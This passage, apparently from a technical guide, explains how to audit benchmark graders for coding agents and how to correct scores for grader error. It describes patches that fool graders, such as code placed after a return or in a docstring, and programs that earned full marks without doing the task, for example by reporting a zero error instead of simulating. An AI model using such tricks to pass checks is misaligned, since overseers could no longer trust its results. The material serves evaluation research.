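| Move the `if` below the `return` in `place`, where it never runs | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** |
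| Put both hunks in comments | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Put both hunks in a docstring | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Rename `can_supply` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Split the comparison over two lines | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Write `in_stock(item) >= quantity` | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Put the `if` at the top of `charge`, which only `place` calls, before doing anything else | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

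Each grader makes five errors, shown in bold, but only two of them are the same.

The most revealing near-misses for a pattern check keep everything the pattern matches but remove its effect. Moving the code below a `return` does this for both text patterns and syntax-tree rules, while moving it into a docstring works only against text patterns. Dropping a hunk usually removes some of the required text too, so it mainly exposes rules that check only one part of the fix. Among equivalent patches, changing the layout tests a text pattern well but can't affect a syntax-tree rule. Solving the problem in another function or file can expose flaws in either kind.

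Reading the grader before writing the patches therefore helps. For each condition the grader checks, the auditor can look for a wrong patch that satisfies it and a correct patch that violates it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent read a grader's source code, list the conditions that decide the verdict, and write a near-miss and an equivalent for each.

The choice of near-misses can greatly change the result of an audit. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into programs for graphics processors and ran a benchmark's official check on them. The check missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of the faults that reduced numerical precision. An audit that used only arithmetic faults would have made the check look much better than it was. These percentages don't apply to pattern checks, because the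 benchmark's check compares numbers and doesn't read code.

Equivalent patches need variety too. In one case from Yin and colleagues, a model wrote a grader for a Django task and tested it on a correct patch, a wrong patch and an empty one. The grader judged all three correctly, but it also rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes. It rejected all four correct patches in the hidden test set because each edited a file with that name. The model's own correct patch had edited `query.py`, so testing more patches confined to that file would not have exposed the rule. The four hidden patches were one repair and superficial variations on it, so their rejection is evidence of only one error.

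### Deleting the grader's own checks

The fifth step tests the audit as much as the grader. If a check disappears and no verdict changes, the audit contains no patch that depends on it. For the text pattern above, the results are:

| Part removed from the text pattern | Patches whose verdict changes |
|---|---|
| The search for `raise OutOfStock` | The one without the hunk in `place` |
| The search for the comparison | The one without `can_supply`, the one with `<`, and the two that rewrite the comparison |
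| The comment filter | The one with both hunks in comments |
| The restriction to added lines | None |

The audit needs another patch because the current ones would not reveal whether the restriction to added lines had stopped working. Suppose the function `reserve` already raises `OutOfStock`. A near-miss could add `can_supply`, leave out the call in `place`, and edit the line next to the `raise` in `reserve`. The diff then contains both required strings, but one of them is on a context line. The grader should fail this patch, but would pass it if it also searched context lines.

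Sometimes no patch can reveal a deletion because another check rejects the same patches. In these cases, Yin and colleagues removed the overlapping check from both versions of the grader and compared them again. They also ignored any deletion that made the grader crash, since a crash is not a changed verdict.

The same team ran a quick test of whether the set of patches could expose three useless graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. To pass, the set had to make each grader get at least one verdict wrong. The third is easy to forget, and only an equivalent patch, which behaves like the reference but is written differently, can expose it.

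### Judging the mismatches by hand

A near-miss can pass because the edit did no harm, and the grader is then right to accept it. Zhang and colleagues made 279 altered solutions for Terminal-Bench and a related science benchmark by cutting reference scripts short or damaging their output. The official tests accepted 90 of them. The researchers examined these 90 and found that 75 met every requirement of the task and 15 were false passes. One harmless edit changed `slope <= 0.0` to `slope < 0.0`. Counting every accepted alteration as an error would have given six times the true number of false passes.

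Du and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a fault only if they had found a valid input on which the altered program failed. Of 8,253 altered programs that compiled and differed from the original, they excluded 869 from the score because they did not meet this condition. The auditor of a pattern check can do the same with a short script that fails on the near-miss and succeeds on the reference patch. This requires running the program only during the audit, so the grader can still work without an environment.

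Patches meant to be equivalent to the reference also need checking. *NFTBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out blockchain transactions, created alternatives to its reference solutions by making changes such as swapping two transactions that don't affect each other. It counted an alternative as valid only if every transaction succeeded and every account ended in the same state as with the reference solution. The benchmark reports how many wrong solutions its grader catches and how many valid alternatives it rejects. An audit of a patch grader should report both figures too.

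The tools that make the patches can also have bugs. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip design benchmarks, had reported that all 60 of its test programs for one set of tasks caught at least 95% of the altered designs, but this was wrong because the program that generated the alterations had a defect.

### What the Veritas audit found

Zhang and colleagues audited published benchmarks this way because they wanted to use the official verdicts as labels. Two of their audits are especially relevant here.

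Agents' Last Exam examined the evaluators for 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code. One AI agent read the code and reported suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each report and rejected it if there was any doubt. Where possible, the researchers then ran the real evaluator on a solution that should trigger the defect.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the first agent | 723 |
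| Survived the second agent's review | 158 |
| Tested by running a solution | 70 |
| Confirmed | 36 |
| Refuted | 2 |
| No conclusion | 32 |

The 36 confirmed findings affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Including findings that survived review but were never confirmed raises the count to 62 tasks, so a citation of this audit is ambiguous unless it specifies which count it uses. Of the 38 findings that a test could settle, 36 were right, which suggests that many of the remaining 120 are too. But the researchers could test only findings they could turn into a concrete solution, and the others may be less reliable.

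Of the 158 findings that survived review, 91 were flaws that made the evaluator too lenient and 29 were flaws that made it too strict. Another 19 were missing checks, which would usually also make an evaluator lenient, and the rest were crashes or inconsistent results. One evaluator for a data-processing task compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another gave 0 to standard syntax for SLURM, a job scheduler for computer clusters. The same audit covered the survival-analysis evaluator, which a line of dead code can satisfy.

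These proportions cover all the findings that survived review, including the majority that nobody confirmed by running a solution. They don't measure how often the evaluators misjudge real submissions.

For DeepSWE, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method. They removed one hunk at a time from the reference patch and ran the tests on the rest. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these shortened patches still got full marks. When they removed a single line instead, the number rose to 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was a comment or documentation, so they reported only the result for hunks.

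Some hunks don't matter, however, because they contain only documentation, a type annotation or a tidier version of code that already worked. Zhang and colleagues call a patch with a missing hunk "incomplete by construction", but that means incomplete compared with the reference patch, which may do more than the task asks. Running the tests confirmed that the patches passed but didn't show that they were wrong, so the 36 tasks are best read as candidates for manual review. A large reference patch also gives this method more chances to find a hunk that the tests don't cover.

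### Why another audit found mostly false fails

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, mostly found the opposite error, in which graders reject correct work. Their benchmark asks agents to repair old software that no longer runs, or to build engineering programs from a specification. While building and checking it, they recorded 28 defects in their graders. Of these, 24 caused the graders to reject correct work and 2 caused them to accept incorrect work.

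One of the two false passes came from a rule that required success on at least 90% of 13 circuit designs, so a program could pass with 12 correct designs and one that was provably wrong. The other was in a fluid-dynamics task, where a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. It used formulas printed in the task description and reported an error of zero, and the grader accepted that number instead of calculating the error itself.

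The two audits probably differ largely because the teams looked in different places. Liu and colleagues investigated cases where the grader and a model's program disagreed, and in all but one of the 28 cases they first assumed that the model was at fault. A correct program that fails produces a visible disagreement, but a wrong program that passes looks like a success, so nobody has a reason to investigate it. Removing hunks from DeepSWE's reference patches has the opposite bias because it produces only patches that should fail, so it cannot reveal a false fail.

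SWE-bench Verified shows the same effect within one benchmark. OpenAI started from tasks that its model often failed and mostly found tests that were too strict, while TestJack started from passing attempts and found tests that were too lenient.

Another reason may be that wrong solutions are easier to make automatically than correct ones. Deleting a line takes no understanding of the task, but writing a different correct fix does. For a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues made equivalent solutions by adding harmless steps such as an extra database lookup, and no grader rejected them. Solutions that took a different approach would have tested the graders harder.

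The timing of an audit may also matter. Liu and colleagues counted errors they found while building their benchmark. Errors that make a strong model fail are likely to be noticed before release, so lenient errors could be more common among those that remain. This is only a guess, and some audits find similar numbers of lenient and overly strict errors. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, repaired its descriptions, reference solutions and tests after an audit. Regrading 1,890 programs changed 83 verdicts from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

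Since the direction of the errors is hard to predict, an audit should sample both passing and failing patches. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to find false fails:

- **Follow the task description literally and see whether the result can pass.** When they did this, they found four accuracy thresholds that the prescribed method could not reach. The same exercise would have exposed the Pylint tests that require a function called `get_annotation`, because nothing in that task's description leads to the name.
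- **Look for independent solutions that fail in the same way.** Three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference, which turned out to use a scale factor missing from the specification. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, though. In another case four programs agreed with each other and the reference was right.

### Testing the grader as a program

Near-misses and equivalent patches are inputs to the grader. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) notes that most earlier research on testing checkers altered their inputs rather than the checker itself. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) altered the grader of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests by changing a database. He treated the grader as a program that needs its own tests.

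Three of his eight tests use known answers: doing nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling must pass. The other five check for side effects. For example, grading must not change the data being graded, grading twice must give the same result, and the order of attempts must not affect their grades.

To see whether these tests work, Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the grader and tried each in three settings. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty version behaved measurably differently from the original, and the tests caught 54 of those. They missed the same fault in all three settings, one that made the grader hide its own errors. The test for error handling detected no error, so it recorded the case as "not applicable". An audit should therefore list skipped checks separately instead of counting them as passed.

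Chen's method also exposed a problem in his own earlier results. To determine the right answer, τ-bench's grader resets the database and runs the reference solution on it, but it does not restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it uses the first verdict. Chen's program graded each attempt again after the session, so it often graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 attempts from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agent that had ranked first fell to third.

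A pattern check can fail in a similar way if it reuses one copy of the repository. `git reset --hard` restores tracked files but normally leaves untracked files in place. If one patch creates `weather/net.py` and the next patch is empty, a rule that looks for that file could pass both. Grading the reference patch and then the empty patch in the same copy would expose this error, but using separate copies or always grading the empty patch first would hide it.

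Chen's tests included no almost correct answers, so they did not reveal that the grader accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one. Chen also could not apply the method to a second benchmark. An audit starts by grading a reference solution, and a program outside that benchmark could not reconstruct the solution's final state.

### Repairing the grader and auditing it again

Fixing a false pass can create false fails. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the developers of SWE-ABS used the reference patches to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. They inspected all 500 tasks, found that 53 had new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method for testing graphics programs more harshly, and their reconstruction also rejected correct programs,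 107 times. After any repair, the auditor should therefore grade the whole set again, including the equivalent patches.

Repeated repairs also make the audit results look better than they should, because the grader's author writes each new rule to handle patches already in the set. Keeping some patches aside gives a fairer test. Du and colleagues chose two test inputs per problem using all the known faults, and those inputs caught 98.0% of the faults. When they chose the inputs using only half the faults, the inputs caught 94.8% of the other half.

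### What a clean audit does not show

A grader that passes every step has separated the correct patches in the audit from the wrong ones, but an agent may still write a patch unlike any of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy verdict.

They audited 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks using the reference patch, an empty patch and, for 131 tasks, a copy of the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. On 138 tasks, every verdict was correct in all three runs. Verdicts on the other two tasks, both from SymPy, changed between runs.

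Yet Yao and colleagues found wrong patches that pass this benchmark's tests. OpenAI's reviewers judged 82 of its tasks to be flawed, and a random selection of 140 tasks would include about 23 of those. The Veritas audit included no equivalent patches for this benchmark, so it could not detect tests that reject correct patches. It could detect tests that accept wrong patches only if they missed the absence of one particular line, and an agent can make subtler mistakes.

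Patches that agents have submitted are also useful in the set, especially ones the grader has misjudged before. The share of audit patches that the grader gets wrong still doesn't measure its error rate in use, because the auditor chose many of them to be difficult. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of real submissions.

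## Correcting and reporting scores from a grader that errs

Anyone who knows how often a grader errs on an agent's patches can correct the agent's score. The correction needs two numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct patches that the grader passes.
- Specificity is the share of wrong patches that the grader fails.

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 wrongly fails 5% of correct patches. When a security scanner is the grader, its recall, the share of insecure programs it flags, is its specificity.

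### From the observed score to the true rate

Let t be the agent's true rate, the share of its patches that are correct, and let s and c be the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Correct patches that pass make up s × t of all patches, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − c) × (1 − t). The observed pass rate p is their sum:

p = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches, of which 400 are correct, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The grader passes 380 of the correct patches and 120 of the 600 wrong ones. The observed score is 50%, compared with a true rate of 40%, and 24% of the passes are false.

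Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here that is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for scores given by language models. The formula works for any pass-or-fail grader, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the grader decides.

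With these error rates, false passes and false fails cancel out at a true rate of 80%. The raw score is too high below that rate and too low above it. An agent that solves nothing scores 20%, and an agent with a true rate of 90% scores 87.5%. If an agent scored 15%, the formula would return −7%, which means either that the error rates don't fit this batch or that chance has played a large part.

The formula divides by s + c − 1, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong patches as often as correct ones. A small J magnifies every error in the inputs. In the example J is 0.75, so an error of one point in the observed score moves the corrected score by 1.3 points. For the security scanners that Lunghi and colleagues ran on RiskyPy, J works out to about 0.08, and the same error would move the corrected score by 13 points, so scores from a grader that weak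 can't be usefully corrected.

### Each agent needs its own error rates

A grader's error rates depend on whose patches it reads. An agent that often leaves abandoned attempts in the file will get more wrong patches past a text pattern, and one that splits long calls over several lines will lose more correct ones. Differences like these can reverse a ranking:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
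| True rate | 45% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Observed score | 48.25% | 56% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.80 | 37.7% | 48% |
| Corrected with the agent's own specificity | 45% | 40% |

Agent A is better, but agent B scores almost eight points higher. Correcting both scores with the average specificity widens B's lead to more than ten points.

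*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same effect in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| How Fiedler estimated Gemma's lead | Lead in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the true answers | +4.8 | |
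| From the raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction gives a wrong result with high confidence. Separate corrections avoid that mistake, but J is so low that their interval is too wide to be useful. The shared correction can fail even when the models' error rates look similar. On the mathematics questions, the data were consistent with an equal J for both models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

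Running tests does not avoid the problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, but some agents lost more than others:

| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
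| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st → 5th |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd → 1st |

If the new verdicts are right and the original tests failed no correct patches, the original tests had a specificity of 56% for the first agent and 65% for the second. Neither assumption holds exactly, since both sets of tests can be too strict.

The UTBoost corrections by Yu and colleagues changed 11 of 45 positions on an earlier SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on an earlier SWE-bench Lite leaderboard.

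### Trying until a patch passes

Developers also use graders to choose among attempts, for example by rerunning an agent until one of its patches passes. Suppose 10% of attempts at a hard task are correct, and the grader passes 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. Then 9.5% of attempts are correct and pass, while 18% are wrong and pass. Only 9.5 / 27.5, or about 35%, of the passing patches are correct.

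More attempts produce more passes, but each pass is no more likely to be correct:

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks where the first passing patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 33.2% |

With ten attempts, the agent appears to solve nearly every task, but two thirds of its accepted patches are wrong. The last column cannot exceed 35%. Eliminating false fails would raise this limit by only one percentage point, while cutting the false-pass rate from 20% to 2% would raise it to 84%. A grader used for selection therefore needs high specificity above all.

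Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a grader has false passes, repeated sampling can improve accuracy only up to a limit, however many samples are drawn. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, as the grader, and much larger test sets as the ground truth. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often if they came from a weaker model. The formula predicts this even if specificity is constant, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs for every correct one. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

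The table assumes every task is equally hard. In the experiments, passes became less reliable as attempts increased, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the remaining hard ones produced more false passes. Stroebl and colleagues also counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each false pass as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing cost nothing. Today's models are much stronger, so their ceilings on these problems would be higher, but the argument still applies to tasks that are hard for them.

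An estimate from first attempts of the share of passing patches that are correct will therefore be too high for patches that survived several rounds of selection, so those patches need a separate check.

### Drawing a sample to check by hand

A reviewer should draw patches at random from both the passes and the fails. Suppose the grader passed 500 of an agent's 1,000 patches. The reviewer checks 100 passes and finds 76 correct, then checks 100 fails and finds 4 correct. Weighting each result by its group's share of all patches gives the true rate:

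t = 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.40

For a 95% confidence interval, write a for the share of checked passes that are correct (0.76), b for the same share among the fails (0.04), m for the number checked in each group (100) and n for the number of patches (1,000). The variance of the estimate is approximately

p² × a(1 − a)/m + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/m + (a − b)² × p(1 − p)/n

which is 0.00068 here. Its square root is 0.026, and 1.96 times that is 5.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 35% to 45%. The last term allows for chance in which tasks the agent happened to get. A score meant to describe only these 1,000 patches can leave it out.

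The same sample gives the grader's error rates, but only after weighting. Suppose instead that the grader passed 100 patches and failed 900, and that the reviewer checks 50 of each and finds 40 correct patches among the passes and 2 among the fails. The 40 represent 80 correct patches among all the passes, and the 2 represent 36 among all the fails, so the sensitivity is 80 / 116, or 69%. Without weighting, the calculation would be 40 / 42, which overstates the sensitivity as 95%.

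Finding no correct patches in a sample of failed patches doesn't rule out that the grader failed some correct ones. If 3% of the failed patches were correct, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20. With 900 failed patches, that 3% would be 27 patches.

There are other ways to spend 200 checks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, this method takes a random sample of all patches, calculates how far the grader's pass rate in the sample exceeds the true one, and subtracts the difference from the overall score. If 12% of the sample are false passes and 2% are false fails, a raw score of 50% becomes 40%. The intervals below come from the standard variance formulas, for the agent with 500 passes:

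| How the reviewer uses 200 checks | 95% interval around 40% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with 100 correct and 100 wrong patches | 32% to 48% |
| 200 random patches, ignoring the grader | 33% to 47% |
| Prediction-powered inference, with 200 random patches | 34% to 46% |
| 100 random passes and 100 random fails | 35% to 45% |

Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse here than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the checks between correct and wrong patches. Following it here means checking twice as many wrong patches as correct ones, which narrows the interval only to 33% to 47%.

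This formula works better than the other corrections when the checked patches come from a different batch, because it requires only that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while the others also depend on the share of correct patches. In the first batch, 76% of passes were correct. On tasks where the same agent's true rate is 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity mean that only 35% of passes are correct, so reusing the 76% would more than double the estimate. But a harder batch may also change the sensitivity and specificity, and checking a small new sample is the only way to find out.

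These intervals also assume that the patches are independent. Several attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true uncertainty larger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in scientific peer review, where GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate an interval, a program drew whole papers at random with replacement, drew new values for these two rates to reflect the small labelled sample, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. It repeated this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. For patches, the program would draw whole tasks instead of papers.

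The reviewer should not know the grader's verdict. In the blind check of their SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues also included 30 test assertions that the audit had not flagged. One of the two researchers judged that the task did not specify the behaviour tested by 3 of these assertions, while the other judged this of only 1. If two reviewers disagree about a patch, a report can give the result under each reviewer's judgement.

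### What to report

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), the verifiers Archipelago and Gandalf had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) too close to separate. Yet Archipelago wrongly rejected about 45 more rubric criteria than Gandalf each time it graded the benchmark. The paper recommends reporting wrongful acceptances and rejections alongside F1.

A report should also count the patches that got no verdict, for instance because the grader crashed. Yin and colleagues list these separately from false passes and false fails but keep them in the totals when calculating the two rates, so that crashing on difficult cases cannot improve a grader's figures.

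Percentages need a stated denominator. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used model-based auditors to search for inputs on which Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches for SWE-bench Verified misbehaved. The score fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper reports that this overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is a share of all tasks. The audit overturned 31.5% of the passing patches.

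The same paper has a table that is a good model for describing graders. For each of its six graders, the table lists who decides (a program or a panel of models), what a positive result does and does not establish, and which experiments use the grader. A pass on the official tests establishes that the required tests pass, but not that the patch is correct. An audit that finds no counterexample doesn't establish correctness either. When Ma and colleagues grade patches, the programs run first and the models can only revoke a pass.

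Researchers may have to withdraw a claim to state accurately what a pass establishes. Liu and colleagues had claimed that their exact checks showed agents had built genuine fluid-dynamics solvers. After a program that simulated nothing got full marks, they retracted the claim and now describe the task as testing whether an agent can deliver a program that works with a specified interface. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the researchers knew this from reading the code, not from the scores.

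For a pattern check, the report can be short. This example imagines a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that each ask for a 10-second timeout on a web request:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the grader matched | A `requests.get` call with a `timeout` argument |
| Which text it read | The function named in the task, in the patched file, without comments |
| Whether anything ran | No; a parser read the file |
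| Observed score | 500 of 1,000 patches passed, and every patch got a verdict |
| Measured errors | By hand, 76 of 100 random passes and 4 of 100 random fails were correct; after weighting, sensitivity was 0.95 and specificity 0.80 for this agent |
| Corrected score | 40%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 45% |
| What a pass establishes | The file parses and the function contains such a call; the call may never run, and its limit may be wrong |
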